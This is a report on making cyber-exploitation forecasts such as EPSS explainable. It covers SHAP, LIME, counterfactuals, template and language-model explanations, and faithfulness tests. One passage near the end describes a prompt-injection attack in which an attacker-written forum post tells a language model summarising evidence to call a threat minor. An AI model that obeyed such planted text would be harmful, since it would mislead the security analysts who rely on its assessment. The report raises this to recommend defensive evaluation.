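The comparison is unfair to version 1, so these results may overstate how much less accurate a readable model is. Jacobs and colleagues designed version 1 to forecast exploitation in the first year after a CVE's publication, but the test covered a 30-day window for CVEs of any age. Version 1 also had far fewer features and older training data.

The largest improvement, from 0.429 to 0.779, came between two opaque models of the same type. Jacobs and colleagues attribute it to more data on exploitation, better features and more careful tuning, some of which might have helped a readable model too. Jacobs and colleagues also trained a neural network, a more complex model, on the version 3 data, and it scored 0.737, slightly below the boosted trees.

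A fairer test would give a readable model the same data and the same 30-day task. FIRST reports that logistic regression and similar models did not fit the data best, which suggests that readable models lose some accuracy, but it does not give the size of the difference. A company choosing a forecasting model should ask its supplier to run this comparison. The company might reasonably prefer a 30-feature model whose reasons its staff can check if it performed nearly as well as one with 1,477 features, but not if it missed twice as many exploited flaws.

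The answer also depends on how much data there is. Version 3 learned from 6.4 million records of exploitation. DARKMENTION had just over 500 records of attacks on two companies. With so few cases, a model with thousands of features could easily have found patterns that were only coincidences.

### Versions 4 and 5

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* dates version 4 to March 2025, when version 3 had become slightly less accurate. Version 4 counts malware detections and detections on individual computers as evidence of exploitation, and draws on hundreds of additional sources that discuss vulnerabilities. Version 5 followed on 15 June 2026.

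The published scores support the conclusions that EPSS version 3 beat version 2 and that version 5 beat version 4, but they are not enough to tell whether version 5 is better or worse than version 3. Version 3 scored 0.779 in a 2022 test, while Empirical Security reported 0.514 for version 4 and 0.633 for version 5 in 2026. The two tests used different dates, sets of CVEs and records of exploitation, and Empirical Security describes its measure without naming it. A random ranking would have scored about 0.04 in the 2022 test and 0.025 in the 2026 test, so the later test was harder by that standard.

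New versions also change individual scores. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows that flaw's score rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on the day version 5 came out. cvelogic's *CVE-2015-6608* shows an older flaw's score falling from 5.56% to 0.19% when version 3 came out and rising from 0.13% to 2.81% on the day of version 4's release. The change of model is a much more likely cause than new information about the flaw arriving on exactly those days.

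Practitioners can easily misread such jumps. Tod Beardsley of the security firm runZero finds changes in EPSS scores more interesting than the scores themselves. He explains in *Not just the score* that a sudden rise "tells me something just happened" to make exploitation more likely. That is a sensible reading on an ordinary day, but on a release day it might lead an analyst to spend the morning looking for an event that never happened. With a readable model, she could compare the old and new coefficients and find the cause herself.

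### Can users see the reasons for an EPSS score?

EPSS scores for individual CVEs do not come with reasons. GitLab's *EPSS Support* lists the CVE, its score and its percentile as the fields that GitLab takes from the public data. Empirical Security's paid EPSS feed adds descriptive information about the flaw, but does not show how much each feature contributed to the score.

Outsiders cannot work out the reasons themselves either. FIRST states in its FAQ that it does not share the model or its code and that no offline calculator has existed since version 2. SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals need the model or a way to run it on altered inputs, so only the people who operate EPSS can use them properly. A company could train its own model to imitate the published scores and explain that model instead, but the two models might produce most of the same scores for different reasons.

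Empirical Security does give reasons for a separate commercial score. Its *New Features* describes "critical indicators", which group the contributions of more than 2,000 inputs into seven categories, such as exploit code, vendor and chatter. Each category can raise or lower the score. Seven categories are quick to read, but they can hide conflicts between features. If one exploit-code feature contributes +3 and another −2, the category contributes only +1. Because the indicators describe the commercial model, a vulnerability manager can't use them to explain an EPSS score.

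She could instead look up the facts that EPSS probably uses, such as whether exploit code exists. Empirical Security's *Foundation Models* documents a paid feed that lists such evidence for each CVE. She may learn something important about the flaw this way, but she cannot learn how much, if at all, the evidence affected the EPSS score.

According to FIRST's FAQ, at least up to version 3, sensors' records of recent attacks helped to train the model but were not an input to the daily scores. Security companies sell these records, and including them would have given away part of what they sell. It would also have led the model to treat CVEs without recorded attacks as safe, when the sensors may have missed the attacks. If a version 3 score rose the day after an attack began, new exploit code or publicity about the attack may have caused the rise, but the sensor records did not directly cause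 it.

### SHAP

Jacobs and colleagues used SHAP to recover some of the reasons they lost when they moved to boosted trees. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, divides a model's output among its features.

Consider an invented model with two signals: published exploit code and chatter on hacker forums. It gives a CVE these chances of exploitation:

| | No forum chatter | Forum chatter |
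|---|---|---|
| **No exploit code** | 2% | 4% |
| **Exploit code** | 10% | 40% |

The model forecasts 40% for a CVE with both signals and 2% for a CVE with neither, a difference of 38 points. SHAP adds the signals in every possible order and averages the effect of each one.

| Order | Exploit code adds | Forum chatter adds |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit code, then chatter | 8 points | 30 points |
| Chatter, then exploit code | 36 points | 2 points |
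| **Average** | **22 points** | **16 points** |

The attributions account for the whole forecast (2 + 22 + 16 = 40). Jacobs and colleagues list this property, called local accuracy, among their reasons for choosing SHAP. They also cite missingness, which means that an absent feature gets no credit, and consistency, which means that a feature's attribution never falls when the model is changed to rely on it more.

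Now suppose the vulnerability manager discovers that the forum posts are fake. She subtracts the 16 points and concludes that the risk is 24%. But the model gives a CVE with exploit code and no chatter only a 10% chance, so removing the chatter lowers the forecast by 30 points. If she fixes flaws urgently whenever the forecast is above 20%, the mistake would make her interrupt a service without good reason.

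The 16 is correct as a share of the credit, but she needed to know what would happen without the posts. Exploit code alone adds 8 points and chatter alone adds 2. The combination adds another 28, which SHAP splits equally between the two signals. It would be more helpful to report the three parts separately: "Exploit code alone would raise the forecast by 8 points and forum chatter by 2. Together they raise it by a further 28." This is easy to read with two signals, but 1,477 features form more than a million possible pairs, so a supplier could report only the few largest interactions.

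SHAP's results also depend on the scale of the model's output. Boosted-tree models usually add up their output in log odds, and SHAP software often explains that total instead of the probability. In log odds, the invented forecast rises from −3.89 to −0.41. The attributions are 2.23 for exploit code and 1.25 for chatter, so exploit code gets 64% of the credit, compared with 58% when the calculation uses percentage points. Both calculations are right, and an explanation should include the scale used.

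The choice of baseline matters even more, because SHAP measures contributions relative to it. In this example, the baseline is a CVE with neither signal. In practice, it is usually an average over a set of other cases, and the software fills in "missing" features with values from those cases. Suppose the supplier compares the CVE only with others that already have forum chatter. The baseline becomes 4%, the chatter gets no credit because every case has it, and the exploit code gets all 36 points of the rise. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for forecasting* warns users that attributions and their meaning can change significantly with the baseline. Readers therefore need to see the baseline stated, for example as "compared with the average new CVE".

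Sixteen signals can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, compared with two ways for two signals, so SHAP software uses shortcuts or samples the possible orders. For decision trees, an efficient method can calculate exact values.

Jacobs and colleagues used SHAP to describe version 3 as a whole by averaging the size of each feature's contribution, ignoring its sign, over many CVEs. The most influential single feature was the number of references in the CVE's record, followed by the tags "remote attackers" and "code execution" and then by exploit code in the public database Exploit-DB. Among categories of features, published exploit code was the most influential. These rankings could help a model maintainer decide which data feeds to monitor most closely, but they don't explain why a particular CVE scored 20%, since the most influential feature overall may have had little effect on that score.

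### LIME and counterfactuals

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple equation to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The equation's coefficients are the explanation. LIME can work with any model it can run, because it does not need access to the model's internals.

The invented example has only four possible versions of the CVE. If LIME weights them equally, the best-fitting equation adds 22 points for exploit code and 16 for chatter, the same as SHAP. If LIME instead gives half weight to versions with one signal removed and a tenth to the version with both removed, the contributions become about 30 and 24 points. The difference comes entirely from changing the definition of "similar", since the model and the CVE are the same.

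With the second set of weights, the equation gives 38% for the real CVE, close to the model's 40%. For a CVE with neither signal, it gives −17%, an impossible probability. The equation describes the model's behaviour only near one case, so an analyst who applied it to a different CVE could get a badly wrong estimate. When there are many features, LIME also has to choose its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same forecast can produce different explanations.

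A counterfactual describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different forecast. For the invented CVE, one would be "Without the forum chatter, the forecast would be 10%." The vulnerability manager needed this kind of explanation when she discovered the fake posts, and it is the simplest of the three to put into words. However, a forecast may have many counterfactuals. If the threshold for urgent action is 20%, removing either signal would bring the forecast below it, so an explanation that mentions only the chatter leaves out an equally good answer.

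Some counterfactuals are useless to the vulnerability manager. BlueKeep's score would fall to 63% if the product were not Microsoft's, but nothing the manager could discover or do would make that true. Useful counterfactuals concern evidence that might prove false or events that might happen soon. Jacobs and colleagues suggest using version 1 to ask how much a forecast would rise if someone released exploit code. For example, an invented flaw in a Microsoft product lets a remote attacker run code, and has three references but no exploit code yet. Version 1 gives it an 18% chance of exploitation, which would rise to 49% if someone published exploit code, so the manager knows to watch for that.

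Even this figure may be too low, because features often change together. When someone publishes exploit code, people write about it and the CVE's record gains references. If the reference count also rose from three to five, the forecast would reach 59%. A counterfactual that changes only one feature can describe a situation that rarely occurs.

### Why none of these methods shows what causes attacks

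SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals describe how a model uses its inputs. Even a perfectly faithful description would not show why attackers choose their targets, because models learn from any pattern that helps them forecast. For example, deleting half of the references in a CVE's record would probably lower the forecast, but attackers would be just as interested in the flaw. In a description of its commercial model, Empirical Security calls references a proxy for attention.

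Some patterns come from the way people keep records. In version 1 of EPSS, being in a Google product multiplies a flaw's odds of exploitation by about 0.4. Jacobs and colleagues think this is because Google is closely involved in the CVE process, so more of its flaws receive identifiers. Listing more flaws lowers the share that attackers exploit. The experts who reviewed the features removed those for several common types of web flaw, such as cross-site scripting. Sensors usually detect attacks on these flaws as a group, without recording which CVE the attacker used. If the experts had left these features in, the model might have learned that such flaws were safe, and a faithful explanation would have repeated the error.

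The direction of an effect can also be unclear, as with the KEV listings that EPSS uses as an input. FIRST speculates, on a page that ThreatCluster has copied, that a KEV listing might reduce later attacks because defenders hurry to fix the flaw, or increase them because it draws attackers' attention. The model learns only the overall pattern, so a positive SHAP value for a KEV listing would not mean that the listing caused attacks.

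Comparing attacks before and after an event would be a better test of cause, and FIRST records dates carefully enough for this. But people tend to write exploit code for flaws that already interest attackers, so attacks might have increased even without the code.

Readable models have the same problem. Almukaynizi and colleagues write that DARKMENTION uses concepts from causal reasoning, but its rules record only correlations. The posts and the attacks could have a common cause, such as a new tool on sale in a private market. If Armstrong's security team persuaded the host to shut the forum down, the Debian rule would stop producing warnings, but the malicious emails might keep arriving.

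## Writing the explanation in plain language

SHAP, LIME and similar methods produce tables of numbers, but analysts need sentences they can read during a shift. With roughly 190 new CVEs a day, software has to write most of these sentences. Older programs fill in templates, which are fixed sentences with gaps for names, dates and numbers. Newer ones pass the numbers to a language model, which chooses the words.

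### How SPLAIN traces a warning to its evidence

SPLAIN, a program that Kazakova and colleagues posted in 2023, uses templates to write explanations for ELLIPSE, a system that searches large amounts of web data for early signs of cyberattacks. IARPA helped fund the work, and three of the seven researchers worked for Leidos, one of the prime contractors on CAUSE.

A warning goes through five steps:

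1. ELLIPSE collects files, tweets and web pages.
2. Programs called sensors count, score, flag or filter this data. One of them scores tweets for outrage.
3. Warning generators turn the sensors' results into forecasts. Some also use the raw data or the output of other models.
4. A fusion program combines related forecasts into one warning.
5. SPLAIN follows ID tags from that warning back to the generators, the sensors and the raw data, and then writes up what it finds.

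The design divides sensors into four types: counters, scorers, event detectors and repositories. Each type can have its own sentence template. A counter's might be "The [name] sensor counted [number] posts about [topic] on [date]." The wording stays the same from day to day, so an analyst learns where to find the important number. If the engineers replace a sensor, they can change its template without changing the others.

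The tags could also reveal double counting. One tweet can reach the fused warning both through a sensor and directly through a warning generator, and an analyst might then treat it as two independent signs of an attack. Software could compare the tags on each route and flag the shared source.

The tags identify the evidence but do not measure how much each piece contributed. In its 2015 plan, IARPA asked for both evidence and weights. One way to measure a sensor's contribution is to run the fusion program again without it. If removing the outrage sensor lowered the forecast from 12% to 11%, SPLAIN could add, "The outrage sensor raised this forecast from 11% to 12%."

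### The outrage example

Kazakova and colleagues published one example of SPLAIN's output. It gives the outrage sensor's average scores toward an unnamed "target X", and a reader can open it to see the two tweets the scores are based on.

| Trigger word | Tweet | Affect | Intensity | Outrage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insanity | "The new policies are pure insanity!" | 46% | 55.8% | 71.66% |
| attack | "This change is an attack on my wallet." | 60% | 41% | 70.15% |
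| **Reported average** | | **53%** | **48.4%** | **70.91%** |

The averages are correct, and anyone can check them. An analyst can also read the tweets and see that both are ordinary complaints, and that "attack" in the second refers to the cost of something, not a cyberattack. She would learn none of this from "threat level high, confidence 31%".

She still cannot tell what the outrage means for the forecast. The example does not give the probability of an attack, or how much these tweets changed it. It also omits the usual level of outrage toward the target, so she doesn't know whether 70.91% is unusual. Nor does it explain how outrage is calculated. Outrage cannot be the average of affect and intensity, because it is higher than both for each tweet.

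Two decimal places make the figure look far more precise than it is. If the sensor found a third tweet with an outrage score of 60%, the average would fall to 67.27%. Writing "about 70%, from two tweets" would be more honest, and an analyst would learn more from the number of tweets than from the decimals.

For each tweet, SPLAIN adds that "the circumplex sentiment model was used". The circumplex, which the psychologist James Russell published in 1980, arranges emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are. The statement is the same for both tweets, so it cannot explain why one scored higher. The researchers concede that some explanations, like this one, can describe only the general method. But even if nobody can trace a direct link from input to output, SHAP or a rerun without the tweets can estimate how much the tweets mattered to the forecast.

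The paper shows that software can assemble a readable, traceable explanation from a complicated system, but it reports no test with users, so it doesn't show that analysts make better decisions with such an explanation.

### Layers of detail

SPLAIN's explanations expand on request, which suits a SOC where several people read the same warning for different reasons. The outrage example covers only one sensor, so the table below extends it to a full set of layers. The forecast and the usual levels in the table are invented.

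| Layer | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Warning | There is a 12% chance that a malicious email will reach company X on Thursday. The usual chance is 8%. |
| Reasons | Forum posts added 3 percentage points and outrage on Twitter added 1. |
| Sensor result | Outrage toward X averaged about 70% over two tweets. It is usually about 40%. |
| Raw data | The two tweets, with their authors, dates and scores |
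| Method | How the sensor calculates outrage and how often its scores have preceded attacks |

A first-line analyst might read only the first two layers. A threat intelligence analyst who doubts the outrage score can open the tweets, and the model maintainer can check the method if the score looks wrong.

Each layer should agree with the ones below it. Here, 8 + 3 + 1 = 12, and the two tweets produce the average above them. If a supplier rounds each layer separately, or updates the top layer without the rest, the totals will not add up and readers may stop trusting the explanation.

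Designers also have to decide which information must always be visible. The study of climate reports found that many readers never open linked details, so they will miss a warning three layers down. If a 40% forecast depends mostly on untested exploit code, the words "not tested" should appear beside the 40%. The address where someone found the code can go in a lower layer.

### Reasons for and against a forecast

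SPLAIN lists the evidence behind a warning, but an analyst may also want to know why the warning could be wrong. *BEEF* (Balanced English Explanations of Forecasts), by Grover, Pulice and colleagues (2019), describes a program that writes reasons for and against a forecast. The program works with any model that sorts cases into two classes.

It begins by collecting many of the model's past predictions and grouping similar cases. It then draws a box around each group. A box is a set of ranges, such as "5 to 40 forum posts and 3 to 12 references", and its label is the prediction that the model gave most often inside it. Cabalar, Martín and colleagues (2021), in *aspBEEF*, set out the three measures that the program uses to adjust the boxes:

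- Purity is the share of cases in a box that have the majority prediction. Higher is better.
- Inclusion is the share of all cases that fall in at least one box. Higher is better.
- Overlap is the space that two boxes share. Lower is better.

To explain a new prediction, the program finds every box that contains the case. Boxes with the same label as the prediction give reasons for it, and boxes with the opposite label give reasons against it. Text templates turn the ranges into English. If no box contains the case, the program gives no explanation.

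Suppose an invented model predicts whether attackers will exploit a CVE, and the program draws these boxes:

| | Forum posts last week | References | Predictions inside | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A, "exploited" | 5 to 40 | 3 to 12 | 90 of 100 are "exploited" | 90% |
| Box B, "not exploited" | 0 to 9 | 1 to 6 | 380 of 400 are "not exploited" | 95% |

The boxes overlap from 5 to 9 posts and from 3 to 6 references, an area of 4 × 3, or 12. A CVE with 7 posts and 4 references falls in both. If the model predicts exploitation, the explanation could read, "For: the model usually predicts exploitation for CVEs with 5 to 40 posts and 3 to 12 references. Against: it usually predicts no exploitation for CVEs with 0 to 9 posts and 1 to 6 references."

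A vulnerability manager can see from this that the case is near a boundary, but she could easily misread the reason against. The boxes contain the model's predictions, not what attackers did, so the 95% does not mean that 95% of such CVEs were safe. If the model is wrong about a whole class of flaws, the boxes will repeat its mistake, and she may see no opposing reason. She would still need the kind of alternatives ODNI requires.

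The method also needs a yes-or-no forecast, so a supplier that used it with EPSS would have to choose a cut-off. At 50%, nearly every CVE would be a "no". With a cut-off of 10%, forecasts of 11% and 90% would both become "yes" and might get the same explanation.

Grover and colleagues proved that finding suitable boxes is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly. Their program therefore uses shortcuts that find good boxes but not necessarily the best ones. Cabalar and colleagues built a version that finds the best boxes by its own definitions of the three measures. In tests reported in a 2020 version of *aspBEEF*, choosing two of four features took this version about 25 times as long with 150 cases as with 60. EPSS version 3 had 1,477 features, so someone would have to select a handful before running the program.

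Grover and colleagues evaluated the original program by surveying 100 anonymous people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They report that the explanations did well, but the ratings were subjective and the participants were not a sample of security analysts. The survey does not establish whether an opposing reason makes an analyst more likely to reject a bad forecast.

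Missing evidence can also matter. A CVE may have a low forecast largely because nobody has published exploit code, and a program that lists only the evidence present would omit that reason. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* presents a method that mentions missing evidence. In an experiment, the method helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

### Is prose clearer than a table?

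Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, compared a table with a written account as ways to explain a neural network's decision to refuse someone credit. Of the 39 people they recruited through social media, 16 saw a table of LIME weights and 23 read an account that a template program had generated from the same weights.

| Question | Table | Prose | Result |
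|---|---|---|---|
| How well did you understand the decision? (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 4.35 | Prose rated higher |
| Which factor mattered most? | 81% correct | 91% correct | No clear difference |
| Which factors favoured giving credit? | 90% correct | 64% correct | Table better |
| Which factors favoured refusing it? | 93% correct | 83% correct | No clear difference |
| Was the decision close? (1 is the right answer) | 2.00 | 1.30 | Prose better |

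People who read the prose felt that they understood more, but they did worse at picking out the factors in the applicant's favour. The formats probably explain some of this. In the table, a minus sign marked every factor against the applicant, so readers could find the others at a glance. The prose named all nine factors in three paragraphs. But it also stated that 81% of the total influence was toward refusal and 19% toward approval, which made it easy to see that the decision was not close. Someone with the table would have had to add up nine numbers, some with 16 decimal places, to work this out.

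The test used one decision, few participants and a subject far from security. It still supports stating a forecast's totals and conclusions in sentences and listing the contributions in a table.

The refusal was also a mistake, since the dataset classed the applicant as a good credit risk. Yet both groups said the explanation would make them trust such a decision more, with average ratings above 4 out of 5. The explanation described the model's reasons but gave no sign that the decision was wrong.

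### Language models as writers

A template program can write only the kinds of sentences that someone has prepared, while a language model can summarise thirty forum posts, explain an unfamiliar product and write separate versions for a first-line analyst and a vulnerability manager. The model's output depends heavily on its input.

In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) give a language model a table with each feature's name, description, value, average value and SHAP attribution. The model writes up to ten sentences about the four features with the largest attributions. It can make mistakes even on this simple task. In their example about a student, the model wrote that the student went out five times when the table listed four, reversed the effect of weekend drinking, and swapped the order of two features.

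The researchers therefore added a checking loop. A second call to a language model extracts the value, direction and rank that the text gives for each feature, and ordinary code compares them with the table. The first model then receives a list of mistakes and rewrites the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful texts by 90%. But the check covers only those three properties, so an invented claim about attackers' motives could still pass.

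A language model can also misinterpret numbers when its input doesn't explain what they represent. *PAIEL* (Kaneko, Okada and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to explain single packets of network traffic, mostly from building control systems. One packet contained the line "Record Data: 12". Without further information, the model described the data as 12 bytes long. After the researchers supplied the relevant part of the protocol's specification, it correctly described 12 as the content to be written. Forecasts need similar definitions, because a language model given "references: 12" might write that there were twelve reports of attacks, when the feature counts links in the CVE's record.

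Giving the model more background material did not always improve its explanations. An expert on the research team rated their accuracy at 4.86 out of 5 with no added material and 4.60 when the model received only passages found by an automatic search. With both the passages and exact definitions, the accuracy rating rose to between 4.84 and 4.89, and the explanations became more relevant. A supplier that retrieves threat reports for its language model should therefore test whether those reports improve its explanations.

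Seven SOC analysts then compared PAIEL with the plain language model on packets from their own work. With PAIEL, their average desire to use the tool rose from 2.57 to 4.29 out of 5, and they thought it helped them understand an alert's impact faster. Readability fell from 3.71 to 3.29 because the extra detail sometimes overwhelmed them. Their rating of how well the text helped them distinguish normal from abnormal traffic also fell slightly, from 3.43 to 3.29. With only seven participants, small differences may be due to chance, and the speed result is based on the analysts' opinions, not measured times.

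### When more evidence changes the answer

*CyTReX* (Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu, 2026) gives a language model a much larger collection of evidence, called an evidence packet, to explain alerts about attacks on solar panels, batteries and other grid-connected equipment. The packet can include signs of abnormal traffic, another model's prediction of the attack type, SHAP attributions, simple rules that approximate that model, and entries from public catalogues of attack methods. The language model writes a ranked list of possible attacks with the evidence for each and notes what is missing.

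The researchers tried five combinations of evidence on six types of attack. The table shows how often the language model's first choice was the actual type.

| Evidence in the packet | Correct first choices |
|---|---|
| Abnormal traffic only | 1 of 6 |
| Abnormal traffic and attack catalogues | 1 of 6 |
| Abnormal traffic and the classifier's guess | 4 of 6 |
| The same, plus SHAP and rules | 2 of 6 |
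| Everything | 1 of 6 |

The classifier was right 99.6% of the time in tests, but when the language model received the fullest packet of information, its top choice matched the true label in only one of six cases. Popoola and colleagues argue that the fuller packet gives a richer interpretation. They accept some broader descriptions as matches, such as "denial of service" for an attack that forces a device to restart. Counted that way, the language model gets four of the six right. The result may also reflect the use of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, and six cases are too few for firm conclusions.

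Even so, a supplier should not allow the program that writes the explanation to change the conclusion. For a forecast, this would mean locking the event and the probability before the language model begins. Popoola and colleagues' system also adjusts the classifier's confidence using this formula:

adjusted confidence = original confidence × (0.5 + 0.5V)

V ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when SHAP and the rules agree on which features matter. If V is 0.5, a 40% forecast becomes 30%. That might be a reasonable way to flag an unclear explanation, but it would be a bad way to adjust a calibrated probability, because disagreement between two explanation methods does not make attackers less interested in the flaw.

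The researchers also tested two kinds of scouting activity that the classifier had never seen. Given the full packet, the language model ranked a replay attack first for both, and none of its three suggestions for either was scouting. The classifier could only pick from the attacks it was trained on, and the language model explained the wrong one in detail. A forecasting model trained on defence companies and used for a hospital could cause the same problem.

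Writing each explanation took about two and a half minutes on an Apple M4 computer. At that speed, one computer could explain a day's 190 new CVEs in about eight hours, but all 318,000 CVEs that EPSS scores would take about a year and a half. It would make more sense to write most explanations only when someone asks for them.

### Typical mistakes

Some errors introduce evidence that does not exist, such as the web domain that Banstola and colleagues' assistant invented. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) considers a less obvious error, in which a language model mentions a personal attribute that the forecasting model never used. Similarly, an explanation of a cyber forecast might name a well-known hacking group as a reason. Even if the group exists and attacks similar companies, the explanation would be unfaithful if the group played no part in the forecast.

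According to *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, language models can also reverse the direction of a SHAP value that seems counterintuitive. The first version of EPSS would be a good test because it slightly lowers the odds of exploitation for memory corruption. If a language model wrote that memory corruption raised the forecast, a reader would have little reason to question it.

Causal wording is harder to catch because every fact in the sentence can be correct. SHAP can support "Published exploit code raised the forecast from 10% to 40%", which describes the model, but not "Published exploit code made an attack four times as likely", which is a claim about actual attacks. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a similar limit for forensic reports, where SHAP values can support an analyst's conclusion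 but cannot prove that a suspect meant harm.

Security adds another risk because attackers may have written some of the evidence. They could use prompt injection, for example by writing a forum post that instructs the language model to describe the threat as minor. A template program would only count or quote the post. Ndichu and colleagues recommend that evaluations of generative tools in SOCs measure resistance to such attacks, along with the rate of invented content, the time analysts save and their workload.

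A well-written explanation can also make a bad forecast harder to recognise. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested this on weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote explanations from SHAP values and also stood in for human readers, making 2,730 judgements across five tasks. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any task but raised confidence, and a control test suggested that the mere presence of text was responsible. When the forecasting model received unusual inputs, the explanations made the simulated readers worse at recognising that its forecasts were unreliable.

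In one task, the judges estimated how far each forecast had missed. They were right 41.7% of the time with SHAP values and accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had the written explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. Always choosing the most common answer, an error of 5% to 15%, would have been right 48% of the time, so the judges were poor at this task with or without the written explanation. The judges were also models rather than people, and both models were well behind the best available in 2026. The study gives a good reason to test written explanations on analysts, but it does not show how analysts would react.

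### Explaining another model's forecast or its own

In He and Martens's system, one model makes the prediction, SHAP calculates how much each feature contributed, and a language model writes up the results. Software can find misstated contributions by comparing the text with the SHAP values, though those values may themselves be a poor guide to the forecasting model.

A language model can also make the forecast itself. If a vulnerability manager asks how likely a CVE is to be exploited, it might answer, "40%, because exploit code is public and forum users are discussing the flaw." The model generated that reason as text, without calculating how much each factor contributed, even though the answer reads like a summary of SHAP results. The 40% may depend more on something the answer omits, such as the vendor's reputation in the model's training data.

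An analyst can check whether the code and posts exist, but this shows only whether the stated facts are true. To find out whether they affected the forecast, someone would have to remove them from the model's input and request the forecast again. Until then, the explanation should have a modest label, such as "Reasons given by the language model, not measured contributions".

A system can also explain the data without explaining the model. PAIEL's language model receives the packet that triggered an alert but not the detector's calculations. It can describe what the packet does, which analysts found useful, but any reason it gives for the alert is a guess.

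### One forecast, written two ways

The invented model with two signals gives a CVE a 40% chance of exploitation if it has both published exploit code and forum chatter. Suppose CVE-B has both. A template could produce this explanation, with the filled-in parts in italics:

> There is a 40% chance that attackers will try to exploit CVE-B somewhere in the world between 7 December 2026 and 5 January 2027. Exploit code was published on 4 December but has not been tested. Without it, the forecast would be 4%. Three forum posts by unknown authors appeared on 5 December. Without them, the forecast would be 10%. The model gives a CVE with neither signal a 2% chance. Of the last 50 forecasts between 30% and 50%, 19 came true.

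The next version, also invented, describes the same forecast in free prose and contains many typical mistakes in a few sentences. The phrases in bold have no support in the record or would mislead the reader.

> CVE-B is **likely** to come under attack **within days**. The release of **working** exploit code on 4 December **triggered** a **surge** of discussion on hacker forums, where **experienced criminals** are **preparing to use it** against **companies like yours**. Similar forecasts **have proved reliable**.

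| Phrase | Problem |
|---|---|
| likely | ODNI's scale calls 40% "unlikely" |
| within days | The forecast covers 30 days and gives no separate figure for the first few |
| working | Nobody has tested the code |
| triggered | The posts came after the code, but may have had another cause |
| surge | There were three posts, and the record has no normal level for comparison |
| experienced criminals | The authors are unknown |
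| preparing to use it | The record shows that people discussed the flaw, not that they planned an attack |
| companies like yours | The forecast covers the whole world |
| have proved reliable | Only 19 of 50 came true, which is good calibration for forecasts of about 40% but not what most readers would understand by "reliable" |

Marking unsupported phrases does not show readers what the prose left out. The prose omits the probability and the effect of removing each signal, so a vulnerability manager would not learn that the forecast falls to 4% if the code is fake.

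Free prose can also be better than the template. A careful writer could state the main point in two sentences: "There is a 40% chance of an attempt to exploit CVE-B by 5 January, mainly because exploit code and forum posts appeared together. Test the code first, because without it the forecast is only 4%." The template gives the same figures but leaves the reader to decide what to do.

A supplier can combine the two methods, using a template for the event, dates, probability and contributions, and a language model to summarise the forum posts and suggest what to check, with a link to the source after each statement. Code can compare every number and name in the summary with the record. It will not reliably catch unsupported wording such as "triggered" or "surge", so someone should regularly check a sample of the explanations against the records.

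## Checking that the explanation matches the model

Comparing a written explanation with the records can show that the text matches them, but not that the records describe what the model did or that the forecast is good. Suppose a model gives CVE-B a 40% chance of exploitation, SHAP calculates each feature's contribution to that forecast, and a language model writes up the results. The forecast, the SHAP values, or the text can be flawed even when the other two are sound.

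| Case | Is the forecast sound? | Do the contributions describe the model? | Does the text match the contributions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone planted the forum posts that raised the forecast, and the text reports their effect correctly | No | Yes | Yes |
| The forecast is calibrated, but the contributions credit the vendor, which hardly mattered, and the text repeats this | Yes | No | Yes |
| The forecast and contributions are sound, but the text reverses the effect of one feature | Yes | Yes | No |

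Only outcomes can show whether the forecasts are sound. Jacobs and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.0162 for version 3 of EPSS in December 2022. Attackers tried to exploit about 4% of CVEs that month, so a forecaster who always gave 4% would have scored about 0.04. Version 3 was clearly better, and its probabilities closely matched the outcomes. But the Brier score depends only on the probabilities and the outcomes, so it would have been the same if the SHAP values attached to the forecasts were completely wrong.

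### Remove the features and rerun the model

If an explanation names the features behind a forecast, changing those features should change the forecast. A model maintainer can test this as follows:

1. Record the forecast and the features that the explanation names.
2. Give those features neutral values, such as "no exploit code", leave the rest alone and run the model again.
3. Restore them, give neutral values to all the other features and run the model again.
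4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same number of randomly chosen features, for comparison.
5. Do this for a few hundred forecasts, because a bad explanation can pass once by luck.

The fall in step 2, called comprehensiveness, should be large, and the fall in step 3, called sufficiency, should be small. This test would have caught the explanation that attributed a 20% forecast to fake exploit code, because removing the code lowers the forecast only to 19%.

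*PROVEX* (2025), which explains alerts about suspicious activity on computers, reports a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15. This means the model's probability fell by 82 percentage points when the activity named in the explanation was removed, and by 15 points when only that activity was kept. A supplier of forecasts cannot aim for the same figures, because a 20% forecast can fall by at most 20 points. The supplier should report the fall as a share of the original forecast, so that a drop from 20% to 5% counts as 75%.

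Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six explanation methods by removing the top-ranked features one after another and tracking the network's score for its original answer. The faster the score fell, the smaller the area under the curve. They tested the methods on four neural networks: two that detect malicious Android apps, one that detects malicious PDFs and one that finds vulnerable source code. The table gives each method's average area over the four networks and the overlap between its top features when the researchers ran it again on the same input.

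| Method | Area after removal (lower is better) | Overlap between runs (1 is identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 1.000 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.353 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.279 |

Integrated Gradients, LRP and Gradients use the network's internal calculations. The other three methods alter the input at random and observe the output. SHAP's poor results may not apply to EPSS, because Warnecke and colleagues used a version of SHAP that samples altered inputs, and software can calculate exact SHAP values for decision trees like those in EPSS. A supplier should therefore test its own combination of model and method.

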